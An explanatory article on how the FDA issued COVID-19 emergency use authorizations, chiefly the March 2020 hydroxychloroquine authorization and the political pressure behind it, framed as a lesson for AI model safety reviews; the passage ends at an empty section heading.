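# FDA emergency use authorization under political pressure during COVID-19, and what it implies for AI safety approvals

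## How the FDA normally approves a drug, and why emergency authorization was created

An emergency use authorization (EUA) is permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use an unapproved medical product, or an approved product for an unapproved use, during a declared emergency. The FDA issued hundreds of them during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020, it authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine and blood plasma from recovered patients as treatments while President Donald Trump was publicly promoting both. It revoked the hydroxychloroquine authorization within three months. The White House also pressed the FDA to move quickly on vaccines, but the agency kept to the standard it had set. Governments have since begun to test the most capable AI models before release, which raises the question of whether an emergency could loosen those reviews in the same way.

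What pressure changed in 2020 is hard to judge without knowing what the FDA does when nobody has declared an emergency.

### The agency and its place in government

The FDA is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Under the U.S. Code, the president appoints the FDA commissioner with the Senate's consent, and the health secretary, a cabinet member, carries out the drug laws "through the Commissioner". The power to approve a medicine therefore legally belongs to the secretary, and the FDA exercises it on the secretary's behalf. The commissioner has no fixed term, and the president can dismiss him or her at will.

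Marty Makary, for example, resigned as commissioner in May 2026, days after Trump had approved a plan to fire him (Collins, Tinker and colleagues, 2026, *FDA chief to depart after Trump signed off on ousting him*). Makary had resisted authorizing fruit-flavored e-cigarettes, and Trump had confronted him about it. The FDA reversed its position the week before he left. Makary had also made enemies among drug companies and anti-abortion groups, so the e-cigarette dispute may not fully explain his departure. The agency has had only acting heads since. Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, said he worried that a string of acting heads "probably will have more influence from the secretary", according to CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally, as temporary FDA head*.

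Drug applications are reviewed by career staff below the commissioner. These physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists are civil servants who normally stay on when the presidency changes hands. They review a company's application, often reanalyze the trial data themselves, and recommend a decision. Ordinarily, a senior career official signs the decision and the commissioner takes no part. The commissioner stays out more by custom than by law, and the custom depends on experienced staff to maintain it. Virtually all of the FDA's senior career officials left in the first year of Trump's second term, according to WSOC-TV's *Trump FDA chief is leaving after angering pharma CEOs, vaping lobbyists and anti-abortion groups* (2026).

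The FDA can also call an advisory committee for difficult or contested products. This is a panel of outside experts who examine the evidence, usually in public, and vote on the agency's questions. The vote does not bind the FDA, and is useful mostly because it lets people see when the agency departs from expert opinion. The agency can also act without consulting a committee. KIOS reported in *FDA commissioner resigns after tumultuous tenure* (2026) that the FDA under Commissioner Makary removed longstanding warnings from some hormone replacement products without convening one, and that he called the committee process "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted and very expensive".

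### The substantial evidence standard

Before 1962 a company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. The company could start selling the drug if the agency failed to act within 60 days. These rules changed because of thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe, Canada and elsewhere had given to pregnant women for morning sickness. Thousands of their children had shortened or missing limbs. In the United States an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had refused the application because the evidence of safety was more anecdotal than clinical, but the manufacturer had distributed the drug to 1,200 American physicians without the FDA's knowledge. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* reports 17 affected births in the US.

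President John F. Kennedy signed the amendments on 10 October 1962. From then on, a company needed the FDA's positive approval before it could sell a new drug, and it had to prove that the drug did what the label claimed. Although thalidomide was a failure of safety, the most lasting change concerned effectiveness, partly because of the bill's sponsor, Senator Estes Kefauver. He had opened hearings in 1959 over a different grievance, that patients paid too much for drugs which companies sold on extravagant claims. Public alarm over thalidomide then carried his bill through both houses without a dissenting vote.

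Congress requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The statute defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. The Supreme Court noted, in an opinion hosted by FindLaw, that the FDA must refuse an application that lacks this evidence. The FDA may still refuse a drug that has it, because the agency must also find that the drug is safe for its intended use and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

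In 2020 the FDA by default interpreted the standard as requiring two such trials, partly to reduce the risk that an ineffective drug would pass by luck. At the usual statistical threshold, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5 percent chance of passing one trial, but only about a one in 1,600 chance of passing two independent trials. Congress also permits the FDA to accept one trial together with confirmatory evidence, and the agency now proposes to rely on that permission in guidance that is still a draft. *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a note from the law firm Arnold & Porter, interprets the proposal as making the former exception the default.

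The FDA notes in its draft *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) that how far one trial can be trusted depends on how plausible the drug was beforehand. Suppose that researchers test 1,000 drugs against a disease, that only 10 of them work, and that a trial detects 9 of those 10. About 25 of the 990 useless drugs would also pass by luck, so nearly three quarters of the apparent successes would be false. A new disease makes such false successes more likely because doctors try existing drugs, often with little reason to expect them to work.

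### Why the comparison has to be fair

Patients recover or die for many reasons besides the drug they took, so researchers need a comparison group to isolate the drug's effect. In a randomized controlled trial, researchers assign patients to the treatment or comparison group at random, which lets them attribute a difference in outcomes to the treatment. An observational study compares patients whose doctors chose to treat them differently, and the doctors' reasons for doing so may explain the result.

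In another example with invented figures, a hospital has 400 patients and a drug that has no effect. Half of the patients are mildly ill, and 5 percent of these die. The other half are severely ill, and 30 percent of these die. Doctors tend to give the drug early, to people who are still fairly well.

| How patients came to be in the group | Mild cases | Severe cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
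| Doctors chose the drug | 160 | 40 | 20 | 10% |
| Doctors chose no drug | 40 | 160 | 50 | 25% |
| Chance assigned the drug | 100 | 100 | 35 | 17.5% |
| Chance assigned no drug | 100 | 100 | 35 | 17.5% |

In the observational comparison, the useless drug seems to cut the death rate from 25 percent to 10 percent. If the doctors had saved it for their sickest patients, it would have looked deadly. Random assignment prevents this error by spreading mild and severe cases across both groups. A real trial would not split them so evenly, and the two groups would differ by a few deaths by chance, but statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

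An analyst who knew how ill each patient was could correct the observational study's bias by comparing treated and untreated patients with mild cases, whose death rate is 5 percent with or without the drug. Researchers routinely make such adjustments, but they cannot adjust for what nobody recorded, and a doctor's impression that a patient is likely to recover is rarely entered in a database. Random assignment tends to balance unrecorded differences as well as recorded ones. A larger observational study does not automatically make up for the lack of randomization, because adding patients makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

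Observational evidence can still be useful, and the FDA says in its 2026 draft that a non-interventional study can count as an adequate and well-controlled investigation. The agency also describes when comparing treated patients with people outside the trial can be informative. Among other things, doctors should know the natural course of the disease well, the two groups should be very similar, and the effect should be so large that bias is unlikely to account for all of it. The first condition is hard to meet for a disease that is only a few months old.

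### Treatment without approval

FDA approval determines which drugs a company may sell and the uses for which it may promote them. Once a drug is approved for one use, doctors may lawfully prescribe it for others, a practice known as off-label use. In March 2020, American pharmacies already stocked hydroxychloroquine for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, so doctors could prescribe it for COVID-19 without an emergency authorization.

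Off-label use is only possible if the FDA has already approved the product for another use. Expanded access, an FDA program, lets patients receive an unapproved treatment outside a clinical trial. It is meant for people with serious illnesses who have no satisfactory alternatives and cannot join a trial. Many patients received convalescent plasma this way in 2020 before the FDA authorized it for emergency use.

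Officials argued about the risks of early access to drugs long before COVID-19. In the late 1980s, studies suggested that an experimental drug called DDI might help AIDS patients who could not tolerate other medicines. Anthony Fauci, who directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases then and in 2020, proposed a "parallel track" that would supply DDI to eligible patients while trials continued. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021) recounts that FDA regulators were wary and that President George H. W. Bush's support encouraged them to adopt the plan. Some public health officials feared that patients who could get the drug anyway would stop volunteering for trials, and that nobody would then find out whether it worked. Patients with no other options could answer that they might not live to see the results.

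### Project BioShield and the first authorizations

Neither route suits a government that wants to give an unapproved product to many people quickly. Congress addressed that problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 provided $5.6 billion to buy vaccines and stockpile other countermeasures, some of which companies had not fully tested. Unapproved medicines in a stockpile are of little use if no one can legally distribute them, so Congress amended the drug law to let the FDA authorize such products in an emergency if it finds that they "may be effective" and that their likely benefits outweigh their risks. Legislators were mainly concerned with bioterrorism, and according to FDLI, the congressional record shows much less concern about natural pandemics.

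They already had a warning about natural pandemics from 1976, when a soldier in New Jersey died of an influenza that federal scientists feared might resemble the 1918 strain. The government set out to vaccinate the whole country. President Gerald Ford, who was running for election that year, reportedly pushed hard for speed, while the World Health Organization advised more caution. Millions of people had been vaccinated when reports began to link the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The pandemic never came. FDLI concludes that Trump was not the first president to want a vaccine quickly in an election year, and adds that some political influence is unavoidable if experts are to remain answerable to elected officials. That is a fair point, though it doesn't settle which kinds of influence are acceptable.

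The FDA used the new power sparingly in the sixteen years after it was created. In 2005 it authorized an anthrax vaccine that it had already approved for other purposes. The first large test was the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009, for which the agency issued 22 EUAs. Several covered familiar products, such as expired lots of approved drugs. One allowed hospital patients to receive intravenous peramivir, an antiviral that the FDA had not approved for any use. The federal stockpile sent out only 2,129 regimens of peramivir, according to a count that the National Academies published, compared with the 12.5 million antiviral regimens it deployed across the country for the pandemic.

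Congress returned to emergency authorization in 2013 with the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Reauthorization Act. The FDA's *Emergency Use of Approved MCMs* (medical countermeasures) describes the act as clarifying the agency's existing authority, but the act also widened that authority by letting the health secretary act before an emergency occurred if there was a significant potential for one. The FDA later authorized occasional products against Ebola, Zika and other diseases that never became epidemics in the United States.

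COVID-19 was of another order. By September 2021 the FDA had issued well over 400 EUAs for it, among them the first ever for a brand-new vaccine. Health Secretary Alex Azar had cleared the way for emergency authorization of diagnostic tests in February 2020. The events that matter most for drugs, plasma and vaccines followed over the next ten months:

- **27 March 2020:** Azar declares that circumstances justify emergency authorization of drugs and biological products.
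- **28 March 2020:** The FDA authorizes hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine, from the federal stockpile, for certain hospitalized COVID-19 patients.
- **15 June 2020:** The FDA revokes that authorization.
- **23 August 2020:** The FDA authorizes convalescent plasma, on the eve of the Republican National Convention.
- **6 October 2020:** The FDA publishes its guidance on emergency authorization of COVID-19 vaccines, after a dispute with the White House.
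- **11 December 2020:** The FDA authorizes the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the first against COVID-19 in the United States.

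## How an emergency declaration changes the legal test

Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act creates emergency use authorizations and sets the test for them. It applies "notwithstanding" the ordinary approval requirements, so while an emergency declaration is in force, the FDA can let an unapproved product onto the market without the substantial evidence that Congress otherwise requires. Officials must complete several steps in order, and the early ones concern the threat rather than any particular medicine.

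### The determination and the declaration

The process starts with a finding that a threat exists. The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* (2020) gives four possible grounds for that finding. The secretary of homeland security can determine that the country faces a heightened risk of attack with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent, or can identify a "material threat" to national security. The secretary of defense can determine that American forces face a heightened risk of attack. The health secretary can determine that a public health emergency affects national security or the health and security of Americans abroad, and that it involves such an agent or a disease that may be attributable to one.

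The health secretary can base the determination on an existing public health emergency or on a significant potential for one. Azar made his determination on 4 February 2020, when the United States had few confirmed cases. HHS's *Declaration That Circumstances Exist Justifying Authorizations Pursuant to Section 564*, which he signed the following month, describes it as a finding of "significant potential for a public health emergency". The official notice, HHS's *Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2020), refers instead to an emergency that already existed.

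The health secretary must then issue an EUA declaration, which states that circumstances justify the emergency authorization of a type of product. Azar issued the first, for diagnostic tests, on 4 February. He added respirators on 2 March (HHS 2020), other medical devices on 24 March, and drugs and biological products on 27 March. None of these declarations contained a finding that a particular product worked. The last covered any drug or biological product a sponsor might propose for the pandemic and left the FDA to judge the evidence for each.

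The EUA declaration is separate from the general public health emergency. Azar (2020) determined on 31 January, under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, that a general emergency had existed nationwide since 27 January. This gave HHS other powers, such as access to emergency funds, but did not change the standard for drugs. Some of the secretary's powers require their own declarations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of U.S. Domestic Response to the 2019 Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (2020). Before 2013, the secretary needed a section 319 determination to support an EUA declaration for a public health emergency. Congress then removed that requirement, according to a footnote in HHS's *Determination of Public Health Emergency* (2020). The general emergency for COVID-19 lapsed in May 2023, but the EUA declarations stayed in force.

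### The request and the FDA's findings

A sponsor then asks the FDA to authorize a product. Companies can do this, but the agency expected many requests to come from government, according to its guidance on how it applies the law, *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017). The sponsor for hydroxychloroquine was the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), part of the HHS office of the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response. That office had also asked for emergency authorization of drugs when Azar issued the March declaration. The FDA must consult the head of the same office and the directors of the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) before it issues an EUA, as far as circumstances allow.

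This arrangement is natural enough when the government owns the stockpile, but it meant that the applicant, the official advisers and the agency making the decision all answered to one cabinet secretary.

The FDA was prepared to act within hours or days if it had already reviewed the data in earlier discussions with the sponsor. When requests compete for its reviewers' time, it considers, among other things, whether a government body supports a request and whether the product is in a government stockpile. Official support can therefore move a product up the queue, but the product still has to pass the same test. The FDA may issue an EUA only if it concludes that:

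- the agent named in the declaration can cause a serious or life-threatening disease or condition;
- it is reasonable to believe, on the totality of the scientific evidence available, that the product "may be effective" in diagnosing, treating or preventing that disease;
- it is also reasonable to believe that the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks;
- there is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

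A further criterion applies only to certain military emergencies, and the secretary can add other criteria by regulation. In its guidance, the FDA says the "may be effective" standard calls for a lower level of evidence than the standard it uses for approvals.

| Question | Ordinary approval | Emergency use authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Is a declaration necessary? | No | Yes, from the health secretary |
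| Which diseases qualify? | Any | Serious or life-threatening ones that the declared agent can cause |
| How strong must the evidence of benefit be? | Substantial evidence that the drug works | Reasonable to believe that the product may work |
| Are controlled trials necessary? | Yes | Only "if available" |
| How does the FDA weigh risk? | The drug must be safe for its intended use, with benefits that outweigh its risks | Known and potential benefits must outweigh known and potential risks |
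| Do existing treatments matter? | They do not bar approval | An adequate, approved and available one rules the product out |

The emergency test is stricter than the test for ordinary approval in one respect, because a company cannot get an EUA if an adequate approved treatment is available. Ordinary approval has no such requirement, so a company can win approval for a new blood pressure drug even though others exist. The FDA may treat an approved drug as unavailable if supplies are too small to meet the need, or as inadequate if some patients cannot take it. The criterion excluded little in early 2020, because the FDA had not yet approved any treatment for COVID-19.

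The most important difference lies in the words "if available". Under section 564 the FDA must consider controlled trials that exist, but it can proceed without them, relying on laboratory experiments, animal studies, case reports and uncontrolled experience with patients. That makes sense for the threats that Congress mainly had in mind in 2004. Researchers cannot ethically expose volunteers to anthrax to test a drug, so a controlled trial may never take place. In a pandemic, by contrast, hospitals are full of potential volunteers, and a well-organized trial can produce results within months. Section 564 does not distinguish between the two situations or require the FDA to ask why researchers have not run a feasible trial.

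Section 564 does not set a minimum for "may be effective", such as a probability of success or a number of patients. The FDA can ask for more evidence, because the statute permits but does not require it to authorize a product that meets the criteria. It did so later in 2020, when it set its terms for vaccines. Its 2017 guidance also suggests that an investigational route, such as expanded access, might suit a product better when there are few or no data on it.

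### Conditions, publication and revocation

Every EUA carries conditions. As far as the emergency permits, the FDA must ensure that doctors and patients know that the authorization is for emergency use, what the significant benefits and risks are, how much remains unknown and what the alternatives are. Patients must also be told that they can refuse. The agency usually meets these duties with fact sheets a few pages long and does not require the formal informed consent that a trial participant would give. If the product is unapproved, the FDA must also arrange for adverse events to be reported and for manufacturers to keep records, but these conditions are optional for a new use of an approved drug.

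The FDA can also restrict who distributes or receives a product, and it may choose whether to require data collection on how well the product works. This choice matters because section 564 does not count authorized use as a clinical investigation, so a hospital can lawfully give an authorized drug to a thousand patients without a comparison group. In its guidance, the FDA encourages sponsors to propose controlled trials that could run alongside an EUA or replace it, but the guidance is not binding on sponsors or the agency.

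The 2020 text of section 564 required the FDA to publish a notice of each authorization and revocation "promptly" in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and to explain its reasons. The Federal Register (2020) carried the notice covering the hydroxychloroquine authorization on 11 September, more than five months after the FDA issued the authorization and almost three months after the agency revoked it. Doctors did not depend on this notice, since the FDA posts its authorization letters online, but the delay shows that "promptly" was a weak deadline. Congress has since strengthened the duty. A later edition of the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* also requires publication on the FDA's website and gives the agency more freedom to disclose data from a company's submissions.

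An EUA lasts until the declaration ends or the FDA revokes it, and section 564 sets no fixed date for either. The agency must review each authorization "periodically" and, if one has been in effect for more than a year, explain to the sponsor in writing what is preventing approval. It may revoke an EUA if the emergency has passed, if the product no longer meets the criteria, or if other circumstances make revocation appropriate to protect public health or safety. Because the statute uses "may", it does not expressly require the FDA to withdraw an authorization that the evidence no longer supports.

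A sponsor can also request revocation. BARDA did so for hydroxychloroquine on 15 June 2020, and the FDA (2020) revoked the authorization the same day, concluding that the drug no longer met the criteria. Hospital patients who had already started taking the stockpiled drug could continue if their doctors found it necessary.

### Courts and liability

People who object to an ordinary FDA decision can ask a court to set it aside as arbitrary. Section 564 makes that much harder. Congress provided that actions under it "are committed to agency discretion", and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on judicial review, exempts such decisions. This protects the FDA against challenges from both companies that want an authorization and critics who think it should have refused one.

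The Association of American Physicians and Surgeons, which wanted wider access to the hydroxychloroquine in the federal stockpile, tested the clause in court in 2020. That September, a panel of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit declined to intervene while the case was pending and observed that emergency authorizations are exempt from review under the Act. In 2021 the court ended the case on a different ground, that the association had not plausibly alleged an injury to any of its members, and never ruled on whether the FDA had judged the evidence correctly. A plaintiff with a constitutional claim might get further, but one who argues only that the FDA misread a study would probably lose.

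Federal law also restricts lawsuits by injured patients, which are another check on bad medicine. Section 564 does not explicitly grant anyone immunity, but the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act (PREP Act) lets the health secretary do so through a separate declaration. The declaration protects those who develop, make, test, distribute or administer a covered product from injury claims, except in cases of willful misconduct. Products with an EUA can qualify. The secretary has not delegated this power to the FDA. Azar issued such a declaration for COVID-19 in March 2020.

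Liability also helps explain why an official might want an EUA for a drug that doctors can already prescribe off-label. The FDA noted in 2017 that the CDC might request an EUA for a new use of an approved drug, often to preserve liability protection under the PREP Act. The FDA also said that the terms of an EUA override different or additional requirements in state law, though it acknowledged that this view was controversial.

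Judges and juries have little say over emergency authorizations, so the main safeguard against a weak one is the judgment of the FDA's staff. Congress, the press and outside scientists can criticize a decision once the agency has published its reasons, but of these, only Congress can reverse it, by passing a law.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation describes the choice the staff face. Suppose a drug works with probability *p*. If it works, it averts *b* deaths per 100 patients treated. Whether or not it works, its side effects cause *h* deaths per 100. Treating 100 patients therefore averts *pb* − *h* deaths on average, so the drug is worth using when *p* is greater than *h*/*b*.

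Suppose a drug would avert 5 deaths per 100 patients if it works (*b* = 5) and would cause 1 death per 100 whether or not it works (*h* = 1). Its chance of working must then exceed 1/5, or 20 percent, for the expected benefit to outweigh the harm. A drug with a 30 percent chance passes, and averts a net average of 0.5 deaths per 100 patients, even though it probably doesn't work. If the disease were deadlier and a working drug would avert 20 deaths per 100, the threshold would fall to 5 percent. It can therefore be right to use a drug in an emergency on evidence that falls far short of what approval requires.

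So far the calculation assumes that early use has no effect on what doctors learn. Suppose 5,000 patients fall ill each month and a trial can give a clear answer in two months. If every hospital offers the drug, fewer patients volunteer and the trial takes six months. After the trial, doctors give the drug to everyone if it works and to nobody if it does not. The table shows the average number of deaths averted over six months, ignoring the few patients in the trial.

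| Policy | Months 1–2 (10,000 patients) | Months 3–6 (20,000 patients) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the trial | 0 | 240 | 240 |
| Authorize now, and the trial still takes two months | 50 | 240 | 290 |
| Authorize now, and the trial takes six months | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The figure of 240 is the 30 percent chance that the drug works multiplied by the 800 deaths it would then prevent among 20,000 patients, after allowing for side effects. Authorization saves 50 more lives than waiting if it doesn't affect the trial, but 90 fewer than waiting if it slows the trial by four months.

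The loss comes from patients who keep taking a useless drug that doctors would otherwise have abandoned. This loss averages *h*(1 − *p*) deaths per 100 patients treated during the delay, or 0.7 with these numbers. A delay of about six weeks cancels out the 50 lives gained at the start.

The result depends on the numbers used. If a drug has almost no side effects, delay appears almost harmless in this model, though in practice a useless treatment can also draw volunteers away from trials of better ones. The FDA can try to protect a trial through the conditions of an EUA. For example, it limited the hydroxychloroquine authorization to patients for whom a trial was unavailable or not feasible.

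### The dispute over the lower standard

Supporters of the lower standard argue that if the FDA withholds a drug that works, patients die who would have lived, and they are harder to count than patients harmed by a bad drug. The Heritage Foundation's *How FDA’s Emergency Powers Speed Drugs, Other Supplies to Fight Coronavirus* presents the authorizations of 2020 as a way to get drugs, tests and equipment to patients sooner. It points out that the hydroxychloroquine EUA let public health authorities obtain the drug from the federal government for COVID-19. Some emergencies also leave no time for a trial. The FDA's guidance notes that certain attacks could require officials to hand out medicine within a few hours of learning of an exposure.

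The case against the lower standard starts with *p*, the least certain number in the calculation. Doctors may know the side effects of an old drug fairly well, but its chance of working against a new disease is a matter of judgment until someone runs a trial. Suppose one reviewer reads a small uncontrolled study and puts the chance at 10 percent, while another puts it at 30 percent. The drug in the illustration would cause a net loss of 0.5 lives per 100 patients by the first estimate and a net gain of 0.5 by the second. Both reviewers may be reasonable, and section 564 requires only a reasonable belief.

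Under the emergency standard, a commissioner who knows what the president wants can accept the optimistic reading of the evidence without lying about it or breaking the law. The ordinary standard gives him much less room because it requires a successful trial, and he can cite that requirement when he wants to refuse.

The case for authorizing a product without waiting for a trial is strongest when a trial is impossible or years away, and much weaker when one is already enrolling patients and could report within weeks. Section 564 leaves it to the FDA to take this difference into account. It also makes political pressure hard to detect afterward, because an official who yielded to the White House could cite the same studies and sign the same letter as one who honestly thought the risk was worth taking.

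## The hydroxychloroquine authorization of March 2020

In mid-March 2020, scientists at BARDA and the FDA wanted more clinical data before recommending hydroxychloroquine or the closely related chloroquine for COVID-19. Less than two weeks later, the FDA authorized both. Little new evidence had appeared in the meantime, but the president had promoted the drugs, donors had offered millions of tablets, and the health secretary's office had told BARDA to get them to the public.

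### The campaign for the drugs

The Democratic majority on the US House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published an account of this period in August 2022. It draws on thousands of pages of emails and other internal documents, and on interviews with senior officials, including Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner in 2020. The majority had a political interest in embarrassing Trump's administration, so the emails quoted in the account are better evidence than its descriptions of events.

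On 16 March, three days after Trump declared a national emergency, the Fox News host Laura Ingraham devoted much of her program to an attorney who promoted hydroxychloroquine. He claimed that a preventive dose would keep the virus from attaching to the body and get rid of it completely. Two days later, Ingraham emailed Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and adviser. The same day, Health Secretary Azar wrote to Hahn and to Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary for preparedness and response, telling them to make sure they were looking at both drugs and how to manufacture them. He mentioned that Ingraham had named a manufacturer on her show.

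On 19 March, with Hahn standing beside him, Trump told a White House press conference that hydroxychloroquine "could be a game changer". He also claimed that the FDA had already "approved" the drugs for COVID-19, which was false, according to BioCentury's *Asserting its independence, FDA revokes chloroquine authorizations*. On 21 March, he cited a small French study on Twitter and demanded that hydroxychloroquine "be put in use IMMEDIATELY".

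The next day, Mehmet Oz, a doctor with a daytime television show, wrote to Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's coronavirus response. He told her that a shortage of the drug was holding up trials, and he passed on findings from the French researcher. He wrote to her again on the morning of 28 March. Birx forwarded both emails to Hahn, the second within an hour and with the comment "We should talk." The FDA authorized the drugs that day.

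People who believed in hydroxychloroquine could evidently reach Hahn, the FDA commissioner, very quickly. However, none of the March messages to him that the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis quotes contains an order to authorize the drug. Hahn told the panel that the White House trade adviser Peter Navarro had pressured him inappropriately over hydroxychloroquine, but he was describing an attempt to restore the authorization after the FDA had revoked it. The evidence that officials applied pressure before the authorization comes mainly from inside HHS.

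### How BARDA came to make the request

Rick Bright directed BARDA until April 2020, when HHS removed him and transferred him to the National Institutes of Health. In May he filed a whistleblower complaint, which The Internet Patrol republished. His lawyers wrote it to get his job back, so it presents his conduct as favorably as possible, but it quotes emails and attaches many of them as exhibits.

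Kadlec's office first asked BARDA about chloroquine on 10 March, before Ingraham's broadcast. A BARDA division head replied that his colleagues were watching the clinical trials but were not enthusiastic. On 17 March an official in Kadlec's office reported that Bayer had offered to donate three million chloroquine tablets, and added, "This can be a BIG immediate win." The scientist who led BARDA's review advised against accepting the tablets until doctors knew whether the drug was useful. He warned that the donation could lead to widespread use without any clinical data. Another BARDA scientist told Bright that the consensus among BARDA and FDA scientists was to wait.

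According to Bright's complaint, the decisive instruction came on 23 March, when HHS's general counsel, Robert Charrow, told him that Azar wanted BARDA to set up a nationwide expanded access program for chloroquine within two days and that the directive came from the White House. Patients would take the drug outside the hospital and enter their symptoms into an app from the software company Oracle instead of seeing a doctor. Later that day, the FDA's chief counsel urged officials to hurry because Trump was to announce the partnership with Oracle that night.

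Expanded access is normally the more cautious route when data are scarce, but the version Charrow described was much looser than usual. On 24 March Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug review center, called Bright and strongly recommended that BARDA request an EUA instead. An EUA could confine the drugs to hospitals, where doctors could watch for side effects. Bright agreed, and over the next few days the two persuaded their colleagues.

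On this account, FDA and BARDA officials used the emergency procedure to limit hydroxychloroquine's distribution. They did not think the evidence called for wide distribution, but they expected a worse outcome if they refused outright. Their compromise gave political leaders an authorization to announce and kept most of the limits that the scientists cared about.

The FDA helped BARDA draft the request. Bright says he edited it to make clear that he was signing under direction and that neither he nor BARDA had wanted it. BARDA sent the request at 11:31 p.m. on 28 March, and by Bright's timing the FDA granted it 32 minutes later, just after midnight, though the FDA dates the authorization to 28 March. The FDA had been working on the matter for days and had prepared a decision memorandum, which makes the quick approval less damning. The speed does suggest that officials had already made the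 decision before BARDA sent the formal request.

In *CLAIM vs. REALITY* (2020), HHS dismissed Bright's complaint as full of "one-sided arguments and misinformation" and maintained that it had moved him to lead a $1 billion testing program. The request for authorization was also formally Bright's, since the FDA addressed its letter of authorization to him and described it as an answer to "your request". Hahn also denied political interference in an interview with BioCentury that April, and promised to rescind the authorization if trials showed that the drugs did not work.

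After Bright claimed retaliation, his lawyers announced in May 2020 that the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that protects whistleblowers, had made a preliminary finding that HHS broke the law by removing him, according to PBS's *Investigators recommend drug whistleblower is reinstated says lawyers*. HHS and Bright later settled, according to the agency's *OSC Announces Settlement Agreement Between HHS and Former BARDA Director* (2021). The finding concerned how HHS treated an employee, and the settlement does not establish whose account of March was right. Still, Bright's account of the directive gives dates and names the officials involved, which makes it hard to dismiss as a grievance invented afterward.

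### What the evidence could show

The FDA never claimed to have strong evidence. In its letter of authorization, *Request for Emergency Use Authorization For Use of Chloroquine Phosphate or Hydroxychloroquine* (2020), it noted that several countries already recommended the drugs for hospitalized patients based on "limited in-vitro and anecdotal clinical data in case series". In-vitro data come from experiments outside the body, and a case series describes a group of patients, usually without a proper comparison group. The letter does not name the individual studies, which the FDA listed in June in the memorandum explaining why it was revoking the authorization.

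The first evidence came from laboratory studies, in which chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine inhibited the virus in cell cultures at concentrations that researchers thought safe doses could produce in people. These results were a good reason to run a trial, but they could not show that enough of either drug would reach the virus in a patient's lungs, or that this would improve the patient's chance of survival. FDA pharmacologists later concluded that the doses the agency had suggested were too low to have an antiviral effect.

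The second item was a brief report on 100 patients in China. It claimed that patients who took chloroquine improved and cleared the virus better than a control group, which the FDA described as "unspecified". Readers could not tell whether the control patients were older or sicker, or had received other drugs. The report also concerned chloroquine, while American doctors were mostly using hydroxychloroquine. The FDA considered the two drugs similar enough for data on one to apply to the other.

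Trump had promoted the French study. It enrolled 36 patients, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, and 20 of them took hydroxychloroquine, some with the antibiotic azithromycin. Over six days, the amount of virus fell more in the treated patients than in the untreated patients, and it fell most in those who took both drugs. The difference was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce one so large.

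Bias was a bigger problem than chance, because the researchers had not assigned patients to the groups at random. The published analysis also left out six people who had started hydroxychloroquine, of whom three had gone to intensive care and one had died. Leaving out patients who do badly makes any treatment look better. The study measured virus in the nose and throat, and it was too small and too short to show whether the drug prevented deaths. The FDA reasoned from other viral illnesses that a lower viral load might predict a clinical benefit, a plausible hypothesis that the study had not tested. The journal retracted the paper in December 2024.

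Bright recalls discussing another small Chinese study with Woodcock on 24 March, the day it came out, which found no statistically significant benefit from hydroxychloroquine. A study that small could easily miss a real effect, so it did not prove that the drug was ineffective. But it was at least as relevant as the report on 100 patients, and the FDA does not mention it in its June summary of what it knew in March.

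The French paper was therefore the main clinical evidence in the drug's favor to appear between 17 March, when the scientists preferred to wait, and 28 March. The standard requires only that a drug "may be effective", so a reviewer might in good faith have decided that the paper justified authorization, though 20 treated patients are a small basis for such a large change of mind.

### The FDA's other reasons

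In its June memorandum, the FDA cited the studies along with the drugs' safety record, their widespread use and the trouble that patients and researchers were having in getting them.

The drugs' safety record made it easier to justify trying them. Doctors had prescribed both for decades, and the FDA's suggested doses were within the approved range. The FDA acknowledged in its March letter that researchers had studied the drugs' safety only for the approved uses, not in COVID-19, yet in June it called their safety profiles "well established". Both drugs can disturb the heart's rhythm, a risk that is easier to accept in a lupus patient whom a doctor has followed for years than in someone seriously ill with a new disease and taking several other medicines. The FDA argued that hospital staff could monitor patients closely, and that hospitalized patients had more to gain than people with mild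 illness.

The drugs were also in short supply. Doctors were already giving them to COVID-19 patients, which left less for clinical trials and for people with lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. Donated tablets could relieve the shortage if the government could distribute them. An EUA could also require fact sheets and reporting, which the existing use of the drugs for COVID-19 lacked.

But the shortage was partly the result of the campaign. On 24 March a director of the drug company Teva acknowledged, in an email meant for Kushner, that there was "heightened demand for chloroquines after the President's press conferences". The president's promotion increased use, which worsened the shortage, which then became a legitimate reason to authorize the drugs. An FDA reviewer could weigh that reason in good faith without ever hearing from the White House. This kind of pressure doesn't show in the agency's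 reasoning because it changes the facts the agency has to consider.

### What the authorization allowed

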